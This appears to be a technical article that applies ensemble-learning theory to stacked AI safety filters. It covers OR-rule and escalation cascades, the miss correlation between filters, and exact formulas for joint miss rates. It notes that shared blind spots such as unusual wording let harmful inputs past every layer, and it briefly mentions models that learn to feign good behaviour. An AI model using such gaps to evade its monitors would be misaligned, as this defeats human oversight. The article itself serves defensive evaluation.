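# Ambiguity and bias–variance–covariance decompositions applied to stacked safety filters

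## How safety filters are stacked and when a stack fails

A safety filter, also called a content filter or guardrail, reads a prompt to an AI system, a response from it or an action it proposes to take, and either flags the item or passes it. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, often place several filters around one model because one filter may catch what another misses. This layering is increasingly common in research and in products, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

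Machine learning has an old, exact theory of why averaging the outputs of several imperfect predictors helps. Most filter stacks instead block when any one filter raises a flag. How much of the theory applies to a stack depends on what counts as a failure and how the stack combines its filters' verdicts.

### Misses and false alarms

A filter needs a line between harmful and harmless content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, uses a list of rules in ordinary language to draw that line. In its example on chemical weapons, asking for help purifying a restricted chemical is harmful, while asking about the properties of household chemicals is harmless.

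A filter's miss rate, written p, is the share of harmful inputs that it passes, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. The two rates have different denominators, so we can't infer from a miss rate of 10% how much harmful traffic a system receives or how many innocent users it flags.

A typical stack might have three filters. An input classifier checks the user's prompt, and so does a guard model, a separate language model that only judges content against a safety policy (Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known one). If both pass the prompt, the chatbot starts to answer, and an output classifier checks the answer. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier produces a new score with every token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts the answer off once the score crosses a threshold. Because these filters read different texts, "input" will from here on mean the request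 together with whatever the system produces in reply. An output classifier misses a harmful input when it lets the harmful answer through.

Miss rates near 10% are realistic even for good filters. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guard models on a benchmark built from 1,993 English and Chinese prompts. The best performer on prompts, PolyGuard-8B, reached an F1-score of 91.17%, where 100% would mean no misses and no false alarms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a recall of 87.7%, or a miss rate of 12.3%, for the company's monitor on biology prompts. OpenAI chose hard cases for that test set, and the miss rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because it depends on the inputs as well as the filter.

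### Three ways of combining verdicts

Most filters give each input a score, say between 0 and 1, and flag the input when its score reaches a threshold. An averaged ensemble takes a weighted average of its filters' scores, with non-negative weights that sum to one, and applies a single threshold to the result. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that averages the scores of a fine-tuned language model, with weight 0.45, and a linear probe, with weight 0.55. The probe is a classifier that takes the protected model's internal activations as input and needs very little compute.

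The OR-rule combines the filters' verdicts by blocking an input if at least one filter flags it. Filters that run one after another, each able to block, form a veto cascade. A veto cascade saves computation because no later filter has to run after a flag. It blocks the same inputs as the OR-rule as long as each filter's verdict on an input does not depend on its position in the sequence. The everyday stack above is a veto cascade.

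In an escalation cascade, a first filter that uses little compute screens every input, a second that uses more compute examines only the inputs the first one flagged, and the stack blocks an input only if both flag it. The first filter can therefore flag many inputs without annoying many users. In the system of Cunningham and colleagues, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic on to the language model, while the system as a whole refused 0.05%. However, if the first filter misses a harmful input, the second never examines it and the stack lets it through.

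The table compares the three rules for two filters, A and B. For illustration, each filter flags at a score of 0.5 or more, and the averaged ensemble uses equal weights and the same threshold.

| Filter A | Filter B | Averaged ensemble | OR-rule, veto cascade | Escalation cascade, A first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flags | flags | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| flags | passes | depends on the scores: 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.6, so it blocks; 0.6 and 0.1 average 0.35, so it passes | blocks | passes |
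| passes | would flag | depends on the scores in the same way | blocks | passes; B never runs |
| passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |

The OR-rule lets a harmful input through only if both filters miss it, while an escalation cascade lets it through if either filter does. The cascade is better for harmless inputs because it blocks them only if both filters wrongly flag them, whereas one mistaken flag is enough under the OR-rule.

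Real systems mix the rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor whose first tier holds several fast classifiers that look for biology or cybersecurity content. A flag from any of them sends the content to a slower reasoning model, which blocks it or lets it through. The first tier therefore uses an OR-rule, and the tiers together form an escalation cascade. Cunningham and colleagues combine escalation with averaging, since the weighted score determines what happens to content the probe has sent on. "Defence in depth", the usual name for layered protection, covers all of these, so readers cannot infer from the term whether another layer makes misses rarer or more frequent.

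### The multiplication argument

The case for stacking filters under the OR-rule is that adding filters lowers the joint miss rate, the share of harmful inputs that every filter in the stack misses. Take two filters that each miss 10% of harmful inputs. Of 1,000 harmful inputs, filter A passes 100. If filter B misses 10% of those, 10 get through both, so the joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%. A third filter that also misses 10% of what reaches it would bring the rate to 0.1%.

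The step from 100 to 10 is weak because it assumes independence, meaning that filter B misses the same share of the inputs filter A missed as of the inputs A caught. B misses 10% of all harmful inputs, but the 100 that got past A are not a random sample of them. They may be the ones with unusual wording, or in a language that neither filter's training data covered well. Without independence, the joint miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 10%. It is zero if no input escapes both filters, and 10% if both miss the same 100 inputs, in which case the second filter adds nothing.

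*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general rule that a stack's miss rate is the product of its layers' miss rates if the layers miss independently. It also remarks that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, find the same gap in research on language-model security, where writers tend to infer that two mechanisms are independent because they look different. OpenAI trains its model to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". Separate training is a reason to expect fewer shared misses, but measuring how many remain requires testing the layers on the same inputs.

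Such results exist, and they are mixed. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, ran filters over proposed actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database, of which 560 carried the label "block". Two of the filters were language models that each missed 10.5% of these actions. Multiplication predicts a joint miss rate of 1.1%; the pair missed 5.2%, or 29 of the 560, almost five times as many. One of those language models did much better beside a set of 174 fixed text patterns. The patterns missed 13.4% alone, the prediction for the pair was 1.4%, and the two together missed 1.3%, or 7 actions. So the same argument was badly wrong for one pair and about right for another on the same test set. (These figures count a referral to a human reviewer as a catch, and nobody was adapting the actions to evade the filters.)

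In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) apply the argument for stacking to AI safety as a whole and show its weakness. They compare one safety technique that fails with probability 0.01 to ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1, where harm occurs only if all ten fail. If the ten fail independently, the probability of harm is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is 0.1, ten times higher than with the single technique.

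Dung and Mai study alignment techniques, meaning methods for making AI systems behave as intended, rather than content filters. They check seven techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail, for example that a model learns early in training to feign good behaviour. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and the supervision of strong models by weaker ones all fit easily into current practice, but they share nearly all their failure conditions. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than measured failure rates. It also does not give the probability that two techniques fail together, since both can be vulnerable under the same condition and still fail on different occasions. For two filters, one can estimate this probability by running both on the same inputs and counting how often they fail together.

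### Counting misses on ten inputs

The example below uses invented numbers for ten harmful inputs to introduce the few statistical concepts needed for a theory of such counts. For each input, the miss indicator a is 1 if filter A misses the input and 0 if A flags it, and b is the same indicator for filter B.

| Harmful input | Filter A | Filter B | a | b | (a − 0.2) × (b − 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
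| 1 | flags | flags | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2 | flags | flags | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | passes | flags | 1 | 0 | −0.16 |
| 4 | flags | flags | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 5 | flags | flags | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 6 | flags | flags | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 7 | passes | passes | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 8 | flags | flags | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 9 | flags | passes | 0 | 1 | −0.16 |
| 10 | flags | flags | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The expectation of a quantity, written E, is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. If we pick one of the ten inputs at random, a is 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 with probability 0.8, so E[a] = 0.2, which is filter A's miss rate. Filter B has the same miss rate.

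Variance measures how spread out a quantity is by taking the expected squared distance from its expectation. For a, the distance is 0.8 on the two missed inputs and 0.2 on the other eight, so the variance is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. For any miss indicator, this sum simplifies to p(1 − p). The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 0.4.

Covariance measures whether two quantities depart from their expectations together. For each input, the last column gives the product of a's departure and b's, and the covariance is the average of these products. An input that both filters miss contributes a large positive number, and an input that only one of them misses contributes a negative one. The column sums to 0.60, so the covariance is 0.06. Only input 7 escapes both filters, so the joint miss rate is 10%, whereas multiplying the two miss rates gives 4%. The difference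 between the joint miss rate and this product, here six percentage points, always equals the covariance.

The size of a covariance depends on the variances involved, so covariances are hard to compare across pairs of filters. Correlation removes that dependence by dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations, which here gives 0.06 / (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.375. For two miss indicators, this is the miss correlation, φ, which Yang notes is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to zeros and ones. A value of 1 means that the filters miss exactly the same inputs, and a negative value means that they share fewer misses than they would if their misses were independent. For many kinds of data, zero correlation does not imply independence, but for two 0/1 variables it does, so the multiplication argument for a pair of filters is equivalent to the claim that φ = 0.

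Ten inputs are far too few to test that claim. If each filter misses two inputs, the filters can share only 0, 1 or 2 misses, which gives a φ of −0.25, 0.375 or 1. One more shared miss is enough to make a pair that looked better than independent look clearly worse.

The theory of averaged predictors usually measures failure by squared error. If a flag counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the right answer on a harmful input is 1. A filter's squared error is then 0 when it flags and 1 when it misses, and its average over the ten inputs equals the miss rate of 0.2. Averaging the two filters' verdicts gives 0 on input 7, where the squared error is 1. It gives 0.5 on inputs 3 and 9, where the filters disagree and the squared error is 0.25. The other seven inputs have no error, so the mean squared error is (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 10 = 0.15. Under the OR-rule, one flag is enough to block an input, so the disagreements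 don't count as failures and the failure rate is 0.10.

The ambiguity decomposition and the bias–variance–covariance decomposition explain exactly where a figure like the 0.15 comes from, but the operator of a stack needs to explain the 0.10. The question is which parts of the theory of averaged predictors still hold when the failure that counts is a miss by every filter.

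## The two decompositions for averaged predictions

In the ten-input example, the average of the two filters had a mean squared error of 0.15, while each filter alone had 0.20. The ambiguity decomposition accounts for that difference exactly. Krogh and Vedelsby derived it for neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994), but it holds for any predictors with numerical outputs. It describes a given set of trained predictors. The bias–variance–covariance decomposition, from Ueda and Nakano's *Generalization error of ensemble estimators* (1996), describes the expected error of a training procedure, averaged over possible training sets.

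### The ambiguity decomposition at a single input

An ensemble combines M predictors, called members. For one input whose right answer is t, the members output f₁ to f_M. Their weights w₁ to w_M are non-negative and sum to one. The ensemble outputs the weighted average F = Σ wᵢfᵢ, where Σ is the sum over all members.

Line 1 splits each member's error into its distance from the ensemble and the ensemble's own error:

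fᵢ − t = (fᵢ − F) + (F − t)

Line 2 squares both sides:

(fᵢ − t)² = (fᵢ − F)² + 2(fᵢ − F)(F − t) + (F − t)²

Line 3 multiplies by wᵢ and adds up over the members:

Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − t)² = Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − F)² + 2(F − t) Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − F) + (F − t)² Σ wᵢ

In the middle term, Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − F) = Σ wᵢfᵢ − F Σ wᵢ = F − F = 0. In the last term, Σ wᵢ = 1. Line 4 rearranges what is left:

(F − t)² = Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − t)² − Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − F)²

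The squared error of the average F equals the members' average squared error minus the ambiguity, which is the weighted spread of their outputs around F.

Line 2 of the proof requires squared loss, because other losses do not expand in this way. Both simplifications before line 4 require the weights to sum to one, and the middle term also vanishes only because F is the weighted average of the outputs. The algebra does not require non-negative weights, but they keep the ambiguity from being negative, so the ensemble's squared error never exceeds the weighted average of its members' squared errors.

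For illustration, suppose three filters with equal weights score a harmful input, for which the target is 1.

| | Score | Squared error | Squared distance from the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Filter B | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Filter C | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

The ensemble's squared error is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, which is the members' average error (0.22) minus the ambiguity (0.06). The ensemble does better than the average member but much worse than filter A, whose error is 0.01. The decomposition guarantees only that the ensemble's error is no higher than the members' average, so the best member can still have a lower error.

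The same calculation gives the 0.15 in the ten-input example. On inputs 3 and 9 the two verdicts are 1 and 0, each 0.5 away from their average, so the ambiguity is 0.25. It is zero on the other eight inputs, where the filters agree. The mean ambiguity is therefore 0.05, and 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15.

The identity is still used to combine AI models. *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (2025) derives it for averaged scores in LLM-PeerReview, a method that combines several language models. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies it to yes/no forecasting questions, where the ensemble's forecast is the average of several models' probabilities. That paper also ranks models by how much worse the next-best team does without them, and treats the ranking as a practical counterpart of each model's share of the ambiguity. However, the ranking probably reflects both disagreement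 and accuracy, since either can make a model hard to replace, and accuracy belongs to the other term of the identity.

### Measuring ambiguity without labels

The right answer t does not appear in the ambiguity, so anyone who can run the members on a set of inputs can compute F and the spread around it without labels. Krogh and Vedelsby average the identity over the distribution of inputs, so that the ensemble's expected error on new inputs equals the members' average error minus the average ambiguity. Only the members' average error requires labels. Unlabelled data, which is usually much cheaper, is enough to estimate the average ambiguity, and more inputs can make that estimate as precise as needed.

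The averaged prediction's squared error cannot be negative, so the members' average squared error on an input is at least as large as their ambiguity there. High ambiguity therefore implies high average error. The members can also have high error when ambiguity is low, because they may all be wrong in the same way.

Krogh and Vedelsby used ambiguity to choose training data. Starting from a single example, they repeatedly drew 800 random inputs and added the one with the largest ambiguity to the training set. Over 40 runs for each training set size, these ensembles had significantly lower error than ensembles trained on randomly chosen examples.

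An operator can compute the ambiguity of several safety filters on a day's unlabelled traffic, but if most of that traffic is harmless, the result mostly describes harmless inputs. Misses occur only on harmful inputs, and someone has to identify those before the operator can measure ambiguity on them, which reduces the saving in labels.

### An experiment with held-out data

Krogh and Vedelsby write, "We want the networks to disagree!" because a rise in ambiguity lowers the ensemble's error if the members' own errors stay the same. One way to increase disagreement is to leave a different part of the available examples out of each network's training data. The examples left out can then be used to test that network. But each network also learns from less data and will make larger errors. Krogh and Vedelsby conjectured that for a good choice of ensemble size and held-out set, the ambiguity would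 rise by more than the average error.

Krogh and Vedelsby tested this on a square wave, a function of one variable that jumps back and forth between two values. They used five networks with the same architecture, a single hidden layer of 20 units, and trained each on all but K of the same 200 random examples. At K = 40, each network trained on 160 examples, and the five held-out sets fit into the 200 without overlap. The networks were weighted equally in the average. Krogh and Vedelsby measured error and ambiguity on 1,000 random inputs and averaged the results over 12 runs for each value of K.

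The ensemble's error was the same with 40 examples held out as with none. Krogh and Vedelsby take this as support for their conjecture "in a weaker form". The extra ambiguity only made up for the lost training data. The held-out examples were still useful, because the error predicted from them using the identity agreed well with the measured error.

Even this result depended on the set-up. Krogh and Vedelsby report that in their many other experiments the curve of error against K could "take on almost any form", and they concluded that it was unclear when to expect the error to fall. They also kept only ensembles in which at least four of the five networks had converged, meaning that training had reached a usable solution. Without held-out data, no network converged in about half of all runs, which seldom happened when the networks held data out. Had they kept every run, holding out data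 would have looked much better, but mainly because more networks converged, which has little to do with ambiguity.

Sollich and Krogh, in *Learning with ensembles*, later answered the question for linear predictors, which are simple enough to solve exactly. The answer depends on regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that keeps a predictor from fitting the noise in its training data. In a very large ensemble, if the penalty is too weak for the amount of noise, holding out some data from each member lowers the error. With the best choice of training set sizes, the ensemble then does as well as is possible with all the data. If the penalty is too strong, the error is lowest when every member trains on all the data. In an ensemble of ten, holding out data also stops helping once the training process is random enough, because the members already differ. Sollich and Krogh expect most of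 this to carry over to non-linear predictors, at least qualitatively. Making members more different therefore helps when they overfit and their errors are partly noise that averaging can remove.

### Expected error over training sets

The ambiguity decomposition is exact for a given set of trained members, but it does not predict how much a newly trained set will disagree. For that, imagine training every member again and again on freshly drawn data while looking at one fixed input. Each output fᵢ now varies from one round of training to the next and has an expectation E[fᵢ] over those rounds. The decomposition uses three quantities:

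- The bias of a member is E[fᵢ] − t, the distance between its expected output and the right answer.
- The variance of a member is E[(fᵢ − E[fᵢ])²], which measures how much its output changes with the training data.
- The training covariance of two members is E[(fᵢ − E[fᵢ])(fⱼ − E[fⱼ])], which is positive if their outputs tend to err in the same direction after the same round of training.

The covariance in the ten-input example was a different quantity, since there the filters were fixed and the inputs varied.

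Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, state Ueda and Nakano's result for M members with equal weights:

expected squared error = (average bias)² + variance/M + (1 − 1/M) × covariance

Here "variance" is the average over the members and "covariance" the average over all pairs of different members. The result follows in three steps. First, split the ensemble's error at its expected output:

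F − t = (F − E[F]) + (E[F] − t)

Square both sides and take the expectation. The cross term contains E[F − E[F]], which is zero, so

E[(F − t)²] = (E[F] − t)² + E[(F − E[F])²]

Since F is the plain average of the members, E[F] − t is the average of their biases. Its square is the (average bias)² term.

Finally, write dᵢ for fᵢ − E[fᵢ]. Then F − E[F] is the average of the dᵢ, and its square is

(1/M²) × (the sum of all dᵢ² + the sum of all products dᵢdⱼ with i ≠ j)

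Each of the M squares has an expectation equal to a member's variance, and each of the M(M − 1) products has an expectation equal to a pair's covariance. Dividing their sum by M² gives (average variance)/M + (1 − 1/M) × (average covariance). If the right answer for the same input can vary, Ueda and Nakano's formula adds a term for that noise, which no ensemble can reduce.

With two members, the variance and the covariance each have a weight of one half. Suppose the target is 1 and each member has an expected score of 0.8 and a variance of 0.06. The squared bias is 0.04, so a single member has an expected error of 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10. If the two members have a covariance of 0.02, their average has an expected error of 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.08. The table extends this to larger ensembles and other covariances.

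| Members | Covariance 0 | Covariance 0.02 | Covariance 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.046 | 0.064 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.060 | 0.100 |
| Limit for very many | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.100 |

As M grows, variance/M approaches zero and the weight on the covariance approaches one. The error therefore falls towards the squared average bias plus the covariance, and adding more members of the same kind cannot reduce it below that limit. In the middle column, adding the second member achieves half of the reduction possible through averaging. In the right-hand column, the covariance equals the variance, so the members vary identically and averaging does not reduce the error.

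Negative covariance would reduce the variance of F more than independence would, but the larger the ensemble, the less negative the average covariance can be. Because the variance of F cannot be negative, the average covariance cannot be lower than −variance/(M − 1). With two members, a negative average covariance can be as large in magnitude as the variance, but with eleven it can be at most a tenth as large.

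Brown and colleagues note that Markowitz published an equivalent decomposition in 1952, in work that became a foundation of portfolio theory. Spreading money over many shares removes the risk specific to each one but not the risk they have in common.

Biases can also cancel if some members tend to predict too high and others too low. This cannot happen with filters that score a harmful input between 0 and 1, because the target is 1 and no score can exceed it, so every filter's bias is zero or negative. Averaging in a filter whose bias is closer to zero still helps.

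### Why disagreement is not a free variable

Brown and colleagues worked out how the two decompositions are related. Both describe the same ensemble error, so the expected value of the ambiguity decomposition must equal Ueda and Nakano's sum. The individual terms do not correspond, because the members' average error and the ambiguity share a part that Brown and colleagues call Ω. Subtracting the ambiguity from the average error cancels Ω.

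One can find Ω by using the ambiguity decomposition a second time, with E[F] in place of the target t. For equal weights,

(F − E[F])² = average of (fᵢ − E[F])² − ambiguity

Take expectations and call the expected value of the middle term Ω. Then

expected ambiguity = Ω − variance of F

Splitting each member's error at E[F] in the same way as before gives

expected average error of the members = Ω + (average bias)²

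Subtracting the ambiguity from the average error cancels Ω and leaves the squared average bias plus the variance of F, which is Ueda and Nakano's formula. Brown and colleagues show that Ω equals the members' average variance plus the average squared distance between their expected outputs and E[F]. Raising Ω makes the members disagree more and perform worse individually.

In the two-member example with a covariance of 0.02, both members have the same expected output, so Ω is just the variance, 0.06. The variance of F is 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04. The expected ambiguity is therefore 0.02, the members' average error is 0.10, and the ensemble's error is 0.08. There are different ways to double the ambiguity to 0.04:

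| Change | Ambiguity | Average error of the members | Error of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Variance rises from 0.06 to 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Covariance falls from 0.02 to −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The same increase in ambiguity can come from more erratic members, which make the ensemble worse, or from members whose errors are less alike, which make it better, so the ambiguity alone can't distinguish the two cases. *LoMETab* (2026), a paper on ensembles for tabular data, reaches the same practical conclusion, that more ambiguity lowers the ensemble's error only if the members' own errors grow by less. Brown and colleagues use the relationship to explain negative correlation learning, a method that trains the members of an ensemble jointly and rewards them for departing from the average.

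### Other combination rules and other losses

The ambiguity decomposition holds only for squared loss, and only when the outputs are combined by an arithmetic mean. People often cite it as the reason why all ensembles work, which *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) calls an error.

Suppose we combine the three scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 by taking the highest instead of the average, which is the nearest equivalent of the OR-rule for scores. The combined output is 0.9, with a squared error of 0.01. The members' average squared error is still 0.22, and their average squared distance from 0.9 is (0 + 0.09 + 0.36)/3 = 0.15. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.07, not the actual error of 0.01. The difference of 0.06 is the middle term from line 3 of the proof, which is no longer zero. This term is 2(c − t)(F − c), where c is the combined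 output, and here it equals 2 × (−0.1) × (−0.3). Because it contains t, the benefit of disagreement now depends on the right answer, and unlabelled data are no longer enough to measure it.

Wood and colleagues looked for a form of the theory that would cover more losses. Their result is

expected loss = average bias + average variance − diversity

with the same additional noise term if the right answer varies. For squared loss, the average bias is the average of the members' squared biases, and the diversity is the expected ambiguity. The two-member example gives 0.04 + 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.08, as before. Training covariance can be positive or negative, whereas diversity in this sense is never negative and always counts in the ensemble's favour when bias and variance stay fixed.

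Average bias and variance seldom stay fixed as diversity changes. They did when Wood and colleagues combined increasing numbers of regression trees of the same depth, and growing diversity accounted for all of the improvement. When they kept ten trees and varied the depth, all three quantities changed. On images of handwritten digits, ensembles of small neural networks were more diverse, but ensembles of larger networks made fewer errors because each network was better. Wood and colleagues therefore advise against maximising diversity for its own sake.

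Their formula holds for Bregman divergences, a family of losses built from convex functions. The family includes squared error and, in effect, cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss that developers usually use to train classifiers. Each loss requires its own rule for combining the members' outputs. The combined output must be the one that minimises the average loss between itself and the members' outputs. This is the ordinary average for squared error and, for cross-entropy, a geometric mean rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

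The choice matters for anyone who averages probabilities and then reports a logarithmic score. Suppose two filters put the probability that an input is harmful at 0.9 and 0.3, and the ensemble uses the ordinary average of 0.6. Under squared loss, the ensemble's loss is 0.09 lower than the average of the two filters' losses, whether the input is harmful or not. Under cross-entropy, it is 0.14 lower if the input is harmful and 0.41 lower if it is harmless. As Wood and colleagues prove, the ordinary average's cross-entropy loss is never higher than its members' average loss, but the size of its advantage depends on the label.

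### Counting errors

An operator who counts misses and false alarms uses 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. Wood and colleagues explain that this loss has no additive decomposition into bias and a variance that is independent of the label. They left open exactly which losses have one. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, answered this for continuous, non-negative losses that are zero only when the prediction is right. Among these, only Bregman divergences and losses that become Bregman divergences under an invertible change of variables have such a decomposition.

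No such decomposition exists for 0/1 loss. Suppose a filter is trained many times on fresh data and flags a certain input in 70% of the training runs. Its expected loss is 0.3 if the input is harmful and 0.7 if it is harmless. A label-free variance would be the same in both cases. The bias would be the loss of one fixed central verdict, which is 0 for one label and 1 for the other. The two expected losses would therefore have to differ by 1, but they differ by 0.4.

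Domingos's *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition* defines variance without reference to the label, but its bias and variance terms do not always simply add. The central verdict is the most frequent one, here "flag", and the variance is the 0.3 probability of a different verdict. The expected loss is 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 if the input is harmful and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 if it is harmless. Variance therefore increases the error on inputs the filter usually gets right and reduces it on inputs the filter usually gets wrong. Unstable training helps on a harmful input that the filter usually misses, because some versions of the filter will catch it.

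For 0/1 loss, Wood and colleagues measure effects instead. The "diversity-effect" is the members' average error rate minus the ensemble's error rate, so it is negative whenever the ensemble does worse than its average member. The bias and variance effects are each defined as the change in error from using one predictor instead of another. These effects always add up to the ensemble's expected error, because all the other terms cancel. The decomposition is therefore valid for any loss, but it is also less informative, since calculating the diversity-effect requires already knowing the ensemble's error.

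Wood and colleagues prove that under 0/1 loss, the diversity-effect cannot be written without the label for any combination rule. Their counterexample applies directly to filters. Suppose three of five filters flag an input and two pass it. The filters' average error is 0.4 if the input is harmful and 0.6 if it is harmless. A stack that blocks the input has an error of 0 if the input is harmful and 1 if it is harmless, so the diversity-effect is 0.4 or −0.4 respectively. For a stack that passes the input, the diversity-effect is −0.6 if the input is harmful and 0.6 if it is harmless, so it depends on the label whichever decision the stack makes.

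The proof covers the OR-rule, under which the dependence takes a simple form. The stack blocks an input whenever its filters disagree, so disagreement always makes the stack better than its average filter on harmful inputs and worse on harmless ones. The joint miss rate covers only harmful inputs, so the label is constant and an exact relation between disagreement and error is possible again.

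## Two filters: the exact joint miss rate

Let a and b again be the miss indicators of filters A and B on a harmful input. The product ab is 1 only if both filters miss the input, so its average over harmful inputs is the joint miss rate.

### Joint misses and disagreement

The square (a − b)² is 1 if the filters disagree and 0 if they agree. It expands to

(a − b)² = a² − 2ab + b²

Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so a² = a and b² = b. Substituting these and rearranging gives

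ab = (a + b)/2 − (a − b)²/2

Averaging each term over the harmful inputs turns this into

joint miss rate = average miss rate − ½ × disagreement rate

The average miss rate is (p₁ + p₂)/2, where p₁ is A's miss rate and p₂ is B's. The disagreement rate is the share of harmful inputs that exactly one of the two filters misses. In the ten-input example, each filter misses 20% of the inputs, and they disagree on inputs 3 and 9, which are also 20% of the inputs. The joint miss rate is therefore 0.20 − 0.20/2 = 0.10, as we counted.

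This is the OR-rule's counterpart of the ambiguity decomposition, since it also subtracts disagreement from average error. It needs no assumption about independence, but both filters must judge the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that this condition fails when one safeguard rewrites the prompt before the next one reads it.

Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020) prove a more general version in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*, crediting earlier work by Lacasse and colleagues. If two classifiers are drawn at random from a collection, the probability that both are wrong equals the average error minus half the probability that they disagree. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) has a four-line proof. Both works are about majority votes, whose error rate is at most four times this joint error. But two filters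 under the OR-rule fail only when both miss, so the identity gives the stack's exact miss rate.

### Averaging the same two verdicts

In the ten-input example, the averaged verdicts had a squared error of 1 where both filters missed the input and 0.25 where only one did. In general, their mean squared error is therefore

P(both miss) + ¼ × P(exactly one misses)

The mean ambiguity is a quarter of the disagreement rate, so the ambiguity decomposition becomes

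mean squared error = average miss rate − ¼ × disagreement rate

The same factor appears in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003), which compares ten measures of how much classifiers differ. One of them is a variance of right and wrong answers across L classifiers. Kuncheva and Whitaker prove that this variance equals the average disagreement times (L − 1)/(2L), which is a quarter for two classifiers.

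The OR-rule gives disagreement twice as much credit:

| Verdicts on a harmful input | Average error of the two filters | Squared error of the averaged verdict | Failure under the OR-rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| both flag | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one flags, one passes | ½ | ¼ | 0 |
| both pass | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the filters disagree, their average error is ½. Averaging removes half of that error and the OR-rule removes all of it.

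The middle term in the proof of the ambiguity decomposition, 2(c − t)(F − c), helps to explain the factor of two. Here c is the stack's verdict, F is the filters' average verdict and t is the target. Under the OR-rule, this term is zero on every harmful input. If the filters agree, F = c, and if they disagree, the stack flags the input, so c = t = 1. The stack's error is then the filters' average error minus the average squared distance of their verdicts from the stack's verdict. When the filters disagree, their squared distances from the stack's verdict are 0 and 1, which average ½. This is twice the average squared distance from their own mean, which is ¼. When they disagree on a harmless input, where t = 0, the middle term is not zero and the disagreement adds a false alarm.

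The factor of two doesn't mean that the OR-rule catches twice as many harmful inputs. A squared error of 0.25 penalizes an output halfway between right and wrong, but a real system has to either block an input or pass it. If it blocks whenever the average verdict is at least 0.5, it is applying the OR-rule. If its threshold is higher, it blocks only when both filters flag the input, so every disagreement on a harmful input becomes a miss.

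### The covariance form

The joint miss rate can also be written in terms of the miss correlation φ. Multiplying out the definition of the covariance gives

E[(a − p₁)(b − p₂)] = E[ab] − p₁p₂ − p₁p₂ + p₁p₂ = E[ab] − p₁p₂

The covariance is also φ times the product of the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Since E[ab] is the joint miss rate,

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

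The first term is the prediction from the multiplication argument, and the second corrects for shared misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed state this identity for safeguards around language models. Engineers have the same problem when they calculate the chance that two machine components fail together. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues, 2022) applies the formula to the possible failures of a pressure tank.

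If two filters each miss 10% of harmful inputs, the product of their miss rates is 0.01 and the product of their standard deviations is 0.09, so the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09φ. The table lists the resulting counts for 1,000 harmful inputs and includes a check of the disagreement form based on them.

| φ | Both miss | Only A misses | Only B misses | Covariance form | Disagreement form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
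| 0 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 0.01 + 0 = 1% | 10% − ½ × 18% = 1% |
| 0.3 | 37 | 63 | 63 | 0.01 + 0.027 = 3.7% | 10% − ½ × 12.6% = 3.7% |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 + 0.09 = 10% | 10% − ½ × 0% = 10% |

The two forms must agree because they describe the same four counts: the inputs that both filters miss, that only A misses, that only B misses and that neither misses. For a pair, the two miss rates and either φ or the disagreement rate determine all four counts. Once a stack has three filters, the miss rates and pairwise figures no longer determine all the corresponding counts.

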